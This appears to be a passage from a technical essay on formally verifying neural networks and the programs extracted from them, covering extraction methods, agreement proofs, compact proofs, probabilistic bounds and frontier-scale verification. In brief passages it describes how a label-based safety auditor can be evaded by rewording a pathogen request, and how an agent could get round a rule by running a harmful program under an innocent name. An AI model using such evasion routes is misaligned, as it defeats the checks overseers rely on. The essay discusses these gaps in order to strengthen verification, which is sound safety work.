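Transformers are harder to decode than the networks MIPS handled because they often store several features in overlapping combinations of numbers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by designing a transformer for extraction. Their Discrete Transformer keeps each intermediate number in its own slot. An attention head can only copy a value from an earlier position, and each small subnetwork usually reads two numbers. During training, they gradually adjust a setting to turn soft mixtures of these options into definite choices.

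The extraction method then checks whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. A formula-finding program called PySR describes each subnetwork, and the method assembles the pieces into Python code. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the simplified program is

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁.

Checking all four possible inputs would prove this formula correct, but the paper reports only test accuracy. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, most of which came from the MIPS benchmark. The program for binary addition was 99 percent accurate, and a program that gives even one wrong answer cannot be proved correct.

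*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers similar in design to GPT-2. The largest type had four layers and about three million weights. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging their values.

Their method first converts the entire transformer into a RASP program. The conversion is exact if layer normalization can be replaced by a linear function. The program is usually far too long to read because every path through the layers becomes a separate variable. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became 56 lines and a four-layer model became 16,201,616. The method then removes lines that have little effect and replaces complicated tables of numbers with simple operations.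 Both programs shrank to three lines that count how often each character has appeared and give the highest score to the most frequent one.

Extraction worked only for transformers that had learned a rule that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks in which the model generalized this way and for nine of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed for all six tasks and languages in which the model did not generalize. This fits the worry that some learned knowledge is too tangled to rewrite. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be rewritten as a simple RASP program, though it might contain such programs for individual tasks.

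The hardest tasks that succeeded included sorting a list of numbers and matching parentheses nested up to 12 deep. But a program counted as a success if it agreed with the transformer's predictions on at least 90 percent of sampled inputs, and the paper proves nothing about what the programs compute. Some programs still contain part of the network. One line of the sorting program is a learned function that the researchers could interpret only by looking at examples, so a proof would have to handle that function the way a network verifier does.

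In larger models, researchers have replaced only parts, such as the single mechanism in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, and left the rest as a neural network.

### Proofs for inputs of every size

The most complete proofs concern some of the smallest networks. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained circuits with at most 12 hidden nodes on 14 relations in family trees and graphs, such as whether a person has a father or whether a path of at most six steps connects two points. They trained on examples with up to 40 people or points, but the proofs cover family trees and graphs of any finite size.

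The extraction method divides the possible inputs into logical cases and computes bounds on the circuit's output in each, much as bound propagation does. In one circuit for the father task, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if the person has no father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if the person has one. The sign of the output therefore gives the right answer in every case, and the circuit reduces to the rule "there is a y such that y is the father of x". A separate procedure then proves that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended one. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic.

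Of 140 attempts, 96 ended with a complete proof, and every task had at least one success. Only two of the ten attempts at the six-step path task succeeded. The first circuit proved for that task reuses two circuits learned earlier for shorter paths. It accepts a pair of points if a path of at most four steps connects them, or if the first point reaches a third point in at most two steps and that point reaches the second in at most four. The formula Hara and Watanabe had written used the same two parts in the opposite order, and the proof showed that the two versions are equivalent.

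The extracted formulas also exposed errors that tests had missed. Two circuits for counting connections made no errors on the validation and test data, but their formulas required the graph to contain at least one point that wasn't red. The circuits would therefore fail on some graphs in which every point is red.

The method accepts a circuit only if its formula is equivalent to a rule that the researchers have already written down, so it cannot certify a rule that a network has learned but researchers don't know. The addition proof has the same limitation. The control programs are less limited, because an engineer can require a pendulum to stay within 23 degrees of upright without knowing how to keep it there.

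| Network | Task | Extracted program | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.7 million weights | Atari Pong | Tree with 769 nodes | Same action after small changes to five situations |
| Size not stated | Toy Pong | Tree with 31 nodes, repaired by hand | Never misses the ball |
| One hidden layer | Cart-pole | Tree with 3 nodes | Pole stays up for ten steps |
| About 48,000–330,000 weights | 15 control problems | One to four linear formulas with conditions | Machine never reaches an unsafe state |
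| About 30 weights, recurrent | Binary addition | Python loop | Correct for ten-digit inputs, without the final carry |
| Up to 7 hidden numbers, recurrent | 31 other list tasks | Python loops | None |
| Small transformers designed for extraction | 20 list tasks | Python formulas | None |
| Transformers with up to four layers | Sorting, copying, matching parentheses | Short RASP programs | None |
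| Up to 12 hidden nodes | 14 relations in families and graphs | Logical formulas | Equivalent to the intended rule for every finite input |

Direct verifiers have proved properties of VGG16, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the Atari network, though those proofs cover only changes to individual images.

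## Does a proof about the extracted program cover the network?

A proof about the extracted program does not by itself cover the network. Zhu and colleagues proved that their pendulum program never reaches an unsafe state, but the network it imitates sometimes failed in simulation.

A proof about the extracted program needs to cover the network only if the network is deployed. If the program replaces the network, only the program needs a proof. The program may do its job better or worse where it differs from the network, but the proof remains valid. If the network stays in use and the program only describes it in order to certify it, a proof about the program establishes nothing about the deployed system until someone has also proved that the two agree.

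Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the network with the extracted program, and Tegmark still proposed this in 2025. But developers have a reason to want to certify the network instead, because it often performs better than the program, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' control problems. Zhu and colleagues' shield uses both the network and the program, so developers don't have to choose between them.

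Replacing the network with the extracted program still leaves a smaller gap between the program in the proof and the program that runs. For example, a proof that a program always stops within a day no longer applies if the program can exploit an operating system bug to rewrite itself, because the proof assumed a machine on which that cannot happen.

### What agreement requires

Let f be the network, p the program and X the input domain. They agree to within ε if

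|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε for all x in X.

If the program's output p(x) is always within ε = 0.01 of the network's output f(x), a proof that p(x) never exceeds 0.5 also shows that f(x) never exceeds 0.51. To prove a limit of 0.5 for the network, a developer would have to prove a limit of 0.49 for the program.

In a classifier, one label's lead over another is the difference between their scores, so if each score can be off by the tolerance τ, the lead can be off by 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this to extend robustness proofs from a pruned network, one with some of its weights removed, to the original. If the right label always leads by more than 2τ in the pruned network, the original is robust too. The theorem takes τ as given, so someone still has to prove that τ is large enough.

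Proving that the program p agrees with the network f to within ε is itself a network verification problem. If p consists of weighted sums, maxima and minima, we can write it with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). A verifier can then treat f − p as a single network and search for an input where |f − p| exceeds ε. The usual limits on network size and input domain still apply.

A method designed specifically to prove agreement would still face the same worst-case difficulty. If p(x) = 0 for every x, agreement means that |f(x)| ≤ ε throughout X. This is an ordinary query about f alone, so a fast method for proving agreement would also answer such queries quickly. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that finding a disagreement larger than ε between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, and they prove the same for finding an input that two classifiers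 label differently.

Certifying a single property through a program seems roundabout. The developer must prove that the program has the property and that the network agrees with the program, and the proof of agreement may be harder than proving the property directly for the network. This approach can save work when there are many properties to prove, because the developer can use one proof of agreement to extend them all to the network, each within its own tolerance.

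One benchmark in the 2026 competition, LinearizeNN, has almost exactly this form. According to Ladner and colleagues, it pairs a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway with a simpler model made of linear formulas, each valid in its own region. The verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the formula. The network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the scenery. A generator inside the network turns these inputs into a picture for the controller, so a proof covers the pictures the generator can produce, which may differ from what a camera would record.

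### Why agreement on tests is not enough

Take the program p(x) = min(max(x, 0), 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5, and a network with five neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 250 ReLU(x − 0.301) − 500 ReLU(x − 0.305) + 250 ReLU(x − 0.309).

The first two neurons compute p. The other three cancel out except between 0.301 and 0.309, where they add a spike of height 1. At 0.305, p is 0.305 but f is 1.305. A tester who compares f and p at −1, −0.99, −0.98 and so on up to 1 will find no difference at any of the 201 points, apart from rounding, because the whole spike lies between the test points 0.30 and 0.31.

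Random tests would probably find this spike, which covers 0.4 percent of the domain. The chance that a thousand random points would all miss it is less than 2 percent. With five inputs, as in the collision-avoidance networks, a spike equally narrow in every direction would cover only about a trillionth of the box.

Tests can prove that f stays close to p if we also know how fast the difference between them can change. Every x in the domain lies within 0.005 of a test point. If the difference changes by at most K per unit of distance and is zero at every test point, it is at most 0.005K everywhere. For the network above, K is 250, so the limit is 1.25, which is too large to rule out the network's spike. With five inputs, a grid with the same spacing would have about 3 × 10^11 points.

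Someone also has to prove the value of K, which means comparing the network's outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related property called global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a given distance to produce outputs within another given distance. Its method runs branch and bound on the differences between two runs of the same network. The method is incomplete, and the paper describes this kind of verification as "much underexplored" compared with local robustness.

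A trained network and a reduced version of it can also agree on the tested inputs without agreeing everywhere. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for *circuits*, small parts of a network that reproduce its behavior while the rest is frozen at constant values. Starting from the full network, they removed one component at a time and kept each removal if the remaining circuit still agreed with the network. One version of the method checked agreement on sampled inputs. The other required α,β-CROWN to prove agreement for a whole region of inputs, by treating the network and the circuit as one network with shared inputs.

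| Images | Sampling: circuits that agree throughout the region | Time | Verifier: circuits that agree throughout the region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 100% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 100% | 991 s |
| Taxiway | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

More than half of the circuits chosen by sampling therefore disagreed with the network on some input near a known image. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for digits, so the extra assurance mainly required more computing time. But the verification covered only small regions around known images, and a circuit is probably easier than a program to compare with the network because it is still a piece of that network.

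Tests can cover every possible input if the set is finite and small. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) translates a tiny network, whose two inputs are each +1 or −1, into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as the computation proceeds. The network and the Petri net give the same result for all four inputs. According to the paper, extending this to arbitrary networks requires a theorem that the translation always preserves what a network computes. Such a theorem would work for a literal translation, but one of a large network is as hard to read as the network itself.

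### Comparing two networks

Most research on agreement compares a network with a smaller version of itself. Developers prune a network to make it faster and then want to know whether it still behaves the same way.

The obvious method bounds each network separately and subtracts. *Differential verification* instead tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Suppose a neuron in the first network receives x and multiplies it by 2, while its counterpart in the second receives y and multiplies it by 1.99. Both x and y lie between −1 and 1, and they differ by at most 0.01. Bounding each product separately allows a difference of up to 3.99. But

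2x − 1.99y = 2(x − y) + 0.01y,

which is at most 0.03 in size. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the limit stays small there too.

Teuber and colleagues built a verifier on this principle, VeryDiff, and compared it with the 2024 version of α,β-CROWN on networks and their pruned versions. VeryDiff proved agreement in 150 queries about collision-avoidance networks, while α,β-CROWN did so in 121. For classifiers of handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved agreement in 352 queries and α,β-CROWN in 175. α,β-CROWN found more disagreements between the digit classifiers, 110 against VeryDiff's 62, probably because its attack program is stronger.

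Over a large domain, a pruned classifier usually won't give every input the same label as the original network, because pruning shifts the boundaries between labels and inputs near them change sides. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same label only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. At 90 percent confidence, the top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the two networks' scores can differ somewhat without changing the label. On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 queries and α,β-CROWN in 18. These proofs covered wide ranges of input values instead of neighborhoods of single examples.

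Differential verification depends on the two networks being similar. Teuber and colleagues assume that both have the same number of layers, and they warn that larger differences in the weights may reduce the method's advantage. Code distillation tries to discard the network's layout, so an extracted Python loop has no layers to match against the network's. The fastest methods for proving agreement are therefore a poor fit for extracted programs.

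Other methods avoid comparing numerical bounds. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, which checks whether two implementations of a large model compute the same function, for example after an engineer has rearranged the weights to run faster. Emerge applies rewrite rules that hold for all values, and succeeds if they show that the two outputs are equivalent. This can work for large models because the rules apply to the structure of the calculation and don't need bounds on every neuron. But both implementations have to perform the same logical computation, and a simplified program usually doesn't perform the same one as the network.

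Roy and colleagues define the standard query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, so that a user can declare two networks equal only if they are the same file. If two different files compute the same function, the verifier has to prove it here too.

Developers can also build the simpler model in a way that guarantees it agrees with the original network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* merges neurons into a smaller network that outputs a range of values guaranteed to contain the original network's output for every input in the domain. If no value in the range violates the property, the original network cannot violate it either. An extraction method could in principle produce programs that return such ranges, but a program that simplified the network too much would return ranges too wide to prove anything. *SimCert* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, certifying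 only with high probability that a compressed network behaves like the original.

### Shorter proofs about the network itself

An explanation of a network can also help with a proof about the network itself, without being turned into a separate program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved performance bounds directly from the network's weights and used their understanding of the network to decide which calculations to skip. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is weak but still valid.

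"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to test exhaustively, and the models were right on 99.92 percent of them on average.

The models solve the task with an attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 gets about 53 percent of the weight.

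Each proof combines a calculation with a theorem that, for any transformer of this design, the result never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on one model's weights therefore gives a proved lower bound on that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
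|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of attention | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if the model answers correctly whenever the competing numbers are copies of a single number, it also answers correctly when they are a mixture. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

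The third proof uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the table of attention scores. The proof keeps this pattern and assumes the worst case for everything else.

The trick in the last row uses a small piece of knowledge to tighten a bound. Suppose we want to minimize A + B, where A = y, B = −y, and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums of A and B gives 0 − 10 = −10. If we know that B depends mainly on y, we can move that part of B into A before minimizing, and the bound becomes 0. In the transformers, this kind of rearrangement doubled the proved accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

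Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. Among proofs of similar length that relied on the attention pattern, models that followed the pattern more closely usually had tighter bounds. For one group of proofs, how closely a model followed the pattern accounted for about 41 percent of the variation between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. It also credits the method to later papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

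These bounds concern average accuracy, which is weaker than a guarantee for every input. An attacker needs only one input on which the model is wrong, and a proved accuracy of 95.31 percent allows for about 787,000 of them, although the model is actually wrong on only about 13,000.

A second problem, likely to get worse in larger models, is that small errors in a proof's approximations can add up. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but they couldn't explain why the errors didn't reinforce each other, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors did. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation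 of this kind.

### Giving up strict proof

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might get around this by estimating what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case. They cite a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu for *heuristic arguments*. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has pursued this idea and funded the work on compact proofs.

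A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are related. Suppose a calculation has 100 errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. A proof must allow for a total error of 1, which occurs if all the errors have the same sign. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is typically around 0.1, and the chance that it reaches 0.5 in either direction is less than one in a million.

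The estimate may be far more informative than the proof, but a new fact can overturn it. If all 100 errors turn positive whenever a certain word appears in the input, the total is 1 for every input that contains the word. Someone who discovers this connection can add it to the argument and revise the estimate, but until then the estimate is wrong and the argument contains no sign of the mistake.

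Heuristic arguments don't meet the standard that Tegmark and Omohundro set, because an adversary who chose the weights could hide such a connection. They also don't reach the certainty required for level 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. They could still improve on tests by estimating the probability of failures too rare to appear in a sample.

### When the network is the only specification

Replacing the network with the extracted program removes the need to show that the two agree, but only if someone can state what the program should do. Critics of Tegmark's addition example object that the proof is circular because people must already know what addition is to prove that an extracted program adds correctly.

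For addition, the objection has a good answer. A specification can state what the result must satisfy without giving a method for computing it. Two laws are enough:

a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1.

Only one operation on the whole numbers from 0 upward satisfies both laws, and neither law mentions digits or carries. Likewise, the specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input, which leaves the choice of algorithm open. In such cases, a network could contribute a method nobody knew, and people could still check it.

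The objection is stronger for tasks like recognizing dogs, where the best available definition of a dog may be a trained classifier. If a developer uses that classifier as the specification, they again have to prove that the program agrees with the network on every picture, even though the network will never be deployed. A successful proof would also guarantee that the program repeats the classifier's mistakes.

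Defenders of replacement can reply that safety often needs only coarser requirements. A developer could prove that a dog-recognition program never leaks private data or writes outside its own memory, and test its answers against the network's. A wrong label would then be a performance flaw rather than a safety failure. This works for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a car that has to brake for dogs, because there a wrong label is dangerous and the coarse requirements don't cover it.

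Vericoding avoids the agreement problem because there is no network that the code must match. Tegmark reported in 2025 that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year, and that his team was applying vericoding to the messaging app Signal. A messaging app is a promising choice because people can specify much of what it should do, such as who may read a message.

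Vericoding can lose knowledge that isn't in the specification. Suppose the specification for a spam filter requires only that it never delete mail from the user's contacts. A program that deletes nothing meets this requirement, and so does one that contains everything a large model has learned about spam. The same guarantee would hold for either program, so a developer who wants the better filter has to compare them on real mail.

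## What would change if verifiers reached frontier scale?

If verifiers could handle the largest models, developers might not need to turn networks into code. But "verifying a frontier model" could mean proving something about one prompt, about every prompt, or about an agent that works with tools for hours, and a developer could make very different claims in each case.

### One prompt, every prompt and long runs

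Suppose an AI assistant manages files on a company's computers, and the company requires that it never issue a command to delete the folder "records". This requirement is formal because a short program can scan the assistant's output for such commands.

A developer can run the model once on an exact prompt and read off the probability of every possible next token. A proof adds something only if it also covers other wordings, or all the replies the model might randomly produce. If a request has 20 words and each could be any of five synonyms, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions of it. A proof could show that none of them makes the assistant issue the command, but it wouldn't cover a request with a different sentence structure.

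With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^4701 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof covering all of them would let the developer claim that no user can write a prompt of that length that makes the assistant issue the command. Tegmark and Omohundro want this kind of guarantee against malicious users.

For this requirement, a filter on the output would give the same guarantee today. A proof about the model would be more useful for requirements that a filter cannot enforce. For example, a loan assistant's decision should not depend on the applicant's name, but a filter that checks one reply can't determine what the assistant would have written for another name. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) adds that filters don't help once a company publishes a model's weights, because users can remove them. But users can also retrain a published model, and the proof covers only the original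 weights.

The assistant might also work for hours, running programs and reading the results, which become part of its next input. A proof about every text that fits into the model's input would cover each step of such a run, whatever the tools returned, so if it shows that no step can issue the command, no run can issue it either. But an agent can do harm through individually harmless steps. The company may allow the assistant to read salary data and to send emails, but not to email the salary data. Or the assistant could write a program that deletes the folder and then run it under an innocent name. To rule this out, a proof needs a model of how commands change the computer.

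Zhou and Tripakis's *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* addresses the same problem for networks that control a machine. They look for an invariant of the machine's state that guarantees safety, so the proof covers runs of any length. For the file assistant, the state would include every file and program it can reach and, if it sends emails, the people who read them.

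### Which reasons for code would survive?

Tegmark and Omohundro say they avoid networks because networks are too messy to verify easily. That objection would be much weaker if verifiers could cover every prompt, but it would still largely hold if they covered only inputs close to a given prompt, because proofs about programs usually cover every input.

A program might still be able to do what a network has learned, but safety would no longer require developers to replace the network with the program. Tegmark urges people to stop assuming that they will deploy powerful networks directly. With frontier-scale verifiers, that advice would need another justification, such as the ease of updating code. A programmer who changes one function has to prove only that function again, while retraining usually changes weights throughout a network. In slides on the Topos Institute's website (2025), Daggitt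 notes that networks have "no semantically meaningful subcomponents". A company that released a new model every month might have to verify each one from scratch.

Developers could also discard networks that fail verification, as they discard programs that come without a proof. But they would then have to train another frontier model, which takes much longer than the minutes an AI needs to rewrite a faulty function.

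Verifiers that could handle frontier models would still need formal requirements to check. Without a formal definition of dangerous advice, for example, nobody can prove that a model never gives it, however fast the verifier is.

Frontier-scale verifiers would also still prove properties only of the network, not of the world it acts in. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) divides a machine's safety proof into two parts. One part proves that the network meets a specification ψ, and the other proves that the machine is safe with any network that meets ψ. A network verifier handles only the first part. The second is ordinary mathematics about the machine and its surroundings, which people write in a proof-checking language such as Agda.

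Suppose a network chooses a car's speed v from the distance d to an obstacle. If the brakes reduce the speed by 5 meters per second every second, the car stops within v²/10 meters, ignoring any delay. The specification ψ is therefore v² ≤ 10d. At 40 meters, it allows up to 20 meters per second, and the car stops just in time. On ice, the brakes might reduce the speed by only 2 meters per second every second, so the car would need 100 meters to stop and would hit the obstacle. The proof that the network satisfies ψ would still be valid. A verified program that chose the speed would have the same problem.

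Trust in the verifier would become a bigger concern. A developer would have to trust a program running on perhaps thousands of GPUs, unless that program also produced proofs that a small checker could verify. Elboher, Isac and colleagues note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that verifiers that produce proofs cannot yet use the simplifications that help other verifiers handle realistic networks.

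Developers could instead verify the verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes a Dafny proof about VeRAPAk, a verifier that divides the input domain into regions and examines each one. The proof covers the part that creates the regions but assumes that the part that examines them is sound. Until frontier-scale verifiers either produce checkable proofs or are themselves fully verified, code will keep its advantage of needing only a few hundred trusted lines.

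### Checking explanations against the model

Frontier-scale verifiers would also help advocates of code distillation, who could use them to prove that an extracted program agrees with its network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an early version of this for parts of language models. Interpretability researchers often replace part of a model with a simpler stand-in, usually a network with one wide hidden layer in which only a few neurons activate on any input. They label each neuron with the concept it seems to respond to, and a safety auditor could block requests that activate neurons with worrying labels.

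Such labels can be fragile. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activates labels for "culture" in the biological sense. After a slight rewording, the strongest labels concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

A verifier bounded the largest difference between a stand-in and the part it replaces, for inputs near a given sentence. It produced sound bounds for every layer of GPT-2, one layer at a time. The differences were substantial and grew in the later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose approximations in the verifier don't explain the trend.

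Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds in the training objective reduced the proved maximum difference by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest labels were guaranteed to survive rewording. GPT-2 itself is probably part of the reason, because swapping one word for a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases.

The stand-ins are still networks, but a verifier could compare an extracted program with a model in much the same way. Better verifiers would therefore make extraction more trustworthy, but a developer who could already prove a requirement for the model would not need extraction for that proof. The main reasons to extract a program would then be that it is easier to read or update, or takes less compute to run.

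### Verifying a network in blocks

Verifiers could handle larger networks by checking them piece by piece, with contracts like those between the functions of a program. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes this approach for systems in which a network is one of several components.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to verify a single network in pieces to save memory, because networks are growing faster than GPU memory. Its framework, CoVeNN, gives an existing verifier a series of smaller problems and repeatedly refines the assumptions that connect them. This could save a lot of memory, because the number of slopes that a verifier optimizes grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. If CoVeNN splits 100 layers into ten equal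 pieces, each piece needs only about a hundredth as many slopes as the whole network.

The main difficulty is finding assumptions that are strong enough to verify the next piece but easier to prove than the final property. Suppose one piece of a network computes y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, and the next computes y₁ − y₂. If the assumption is only that y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 0.5, the best bound provable for the second piece is y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1. Adding y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5 to the assumption solves the problem for the second piece, but proving it for the first piece is as hard as the original problem.

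*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a similar plan for a complete language model. Each block of the model gets a box of possible inputs. The proof works if every output a block can produce from inputs in its box fits into the next block's box. This doesn't yet work for GPT-2. At layer 6, for example, the box was about five times too small. The researchers could enlarge it, but the block's outputs would spread further and might no longer fit into the next box. They could also use more computing time to get tighter bounds, or retrain the blocks that spread their inputs too widely.

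### Training networks to be verifiable

Retraining might achieve the most because it changes the network itself, but it usually lowers accuracy. The certified-training benchmark includes two classifiers for TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two classifiers label 41 and 42 percent of unchanged images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness to one-level changes for 28 percent.

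Nobody has measured how much ability a frontier language model would lose in gaining a similar guarantee. The improvement on GPT-2 came from retraining a stand-in, so GPT-2 itself kept its abilities but became no more robust. If a company could either train a network to be verifiable or replace it with verified code, it would probably choose whichever lost less ability.

Current models violate many of the requirements people would like to prove. Retraining also addresses this problem, which a better verifier cannot solve. A frontier-scale verifier might at first return "violated" far more often than "holds". These results would still be useful because each violation would come with an input that developers could study and use in training.

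### Guarantees with probabilities

Some methods only run the model, without reasoning about its internals. The compute they need depends mainly on the number of runs, so they already work on much larger models.

Wadhwa and colleagues' tool BEAVER bounds the probability that a model's reply to one prompt meets a requirement. It explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most likely. Suppose it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.7 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.2. The remaining replies, with a total of 0.1, may or may not be acceptable, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.7 and 0.8. These bounds are certain, apart from rounding, and further exploration can only narrow the range.

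Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt encouraged the model to misbehave, and the model had to continue the text without becoming toxic, as judged by a separate classifier. BEAVER labeled a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable reply was at least 90 percent, and risky if it was lower.

| Model | Safe | Risky | Undecided |
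|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. A trillion-parameter model would need more hardware per run, but not necessarily more runs. Sound bounds for all the possible replies to one exact prompt therefore seem feasible at frontier scale.

The main limit is the length of the reply, which Wadhwa and colleagues capped at 16 or 32 tokens. To save memory, BEAVER drops the least likely tokens at each step and counts their probability as undecided. If it dropped 1 percent at every step, up to 28 percent of the total probability would be undecided after 32 tokens and over 99 percent after 500. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer replies as the next challenge.

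A developer can instead sample complete replies, whatever their length. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe how to turn such samples into a confidence interval. If none of n replies is harmful, the probability of harm is at most

1 − 0.005^(1/n)

with 99 percent confidence. For 1,000 replies, this is about 0.5 percent. Getting it down to one in a million takes about 5.3 million replies, all harmless. Even that may not be enough for a popular service, since a model that gives a billion replies a day could still produce a thousand harmful ones.

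These results concern one prompt. To cover more, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial ones and ran BEAVER on each. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that, for every model, at least 42 percent of the collection was risky. These figures don't cover new prompts that an attacker might write.

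*Conformal methods* have the same weakness. Ladner and colleagues report that two competition tools, NNV and its successor n2v, include them, and that NNV's version scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. A conformal method runs the network on, say, 999 random inputs from the domain and records the worst result. One more random input is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it is worse than all the others is at most one in a thousand. This requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But the sample would probably miss a dangerous region that fills a trillionth of the domain, and an attacker needs only one input from that region.

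*Randomized smoothing* does protect against inputs chosen by an attacker, but it changes the system by adding random noise to the input many times, running the network on each noisy copy and returning the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the winning answer has probability p. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Moving the input by a distance r lowers z to z − r/σ at worst, so the answer keeps its majority as long as r < σz. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the safe distance is about 0.58.

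This argument works for a network of any size, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the network. Each answer requires running the network many times, noise usually makes the answer less accurate, and the developer can only estimate p from samples. Wadhwa and colleagues mention certificates based on sampling or smoothing for multi-turn conversations and for an agent's choice of tools, which are steps toward guarantees about long runs. But Tegmark and Omohundro expect an adversary to find any weakness that a proof doesn't rule out, and statistical guarantees don't rule out every weakness.

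### A verifier written by AI

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs about code much easier to produce. AI can also help build neural network verifiers, such as Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running Opus 4.8. The name refers to *vibe coding*, in which a person tells an AI what to build and leaves the programming to it. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding".

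Vibecheck took second place in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 with 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, a tool that grew out of eight years of research. It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, and it also came second in the extended track. Wehbe and Bak's group entered its older tool nnenum as well, which finished eleventh with 489.3 points. (It attempted only about half as many benchmarks and ran without a GPU.)

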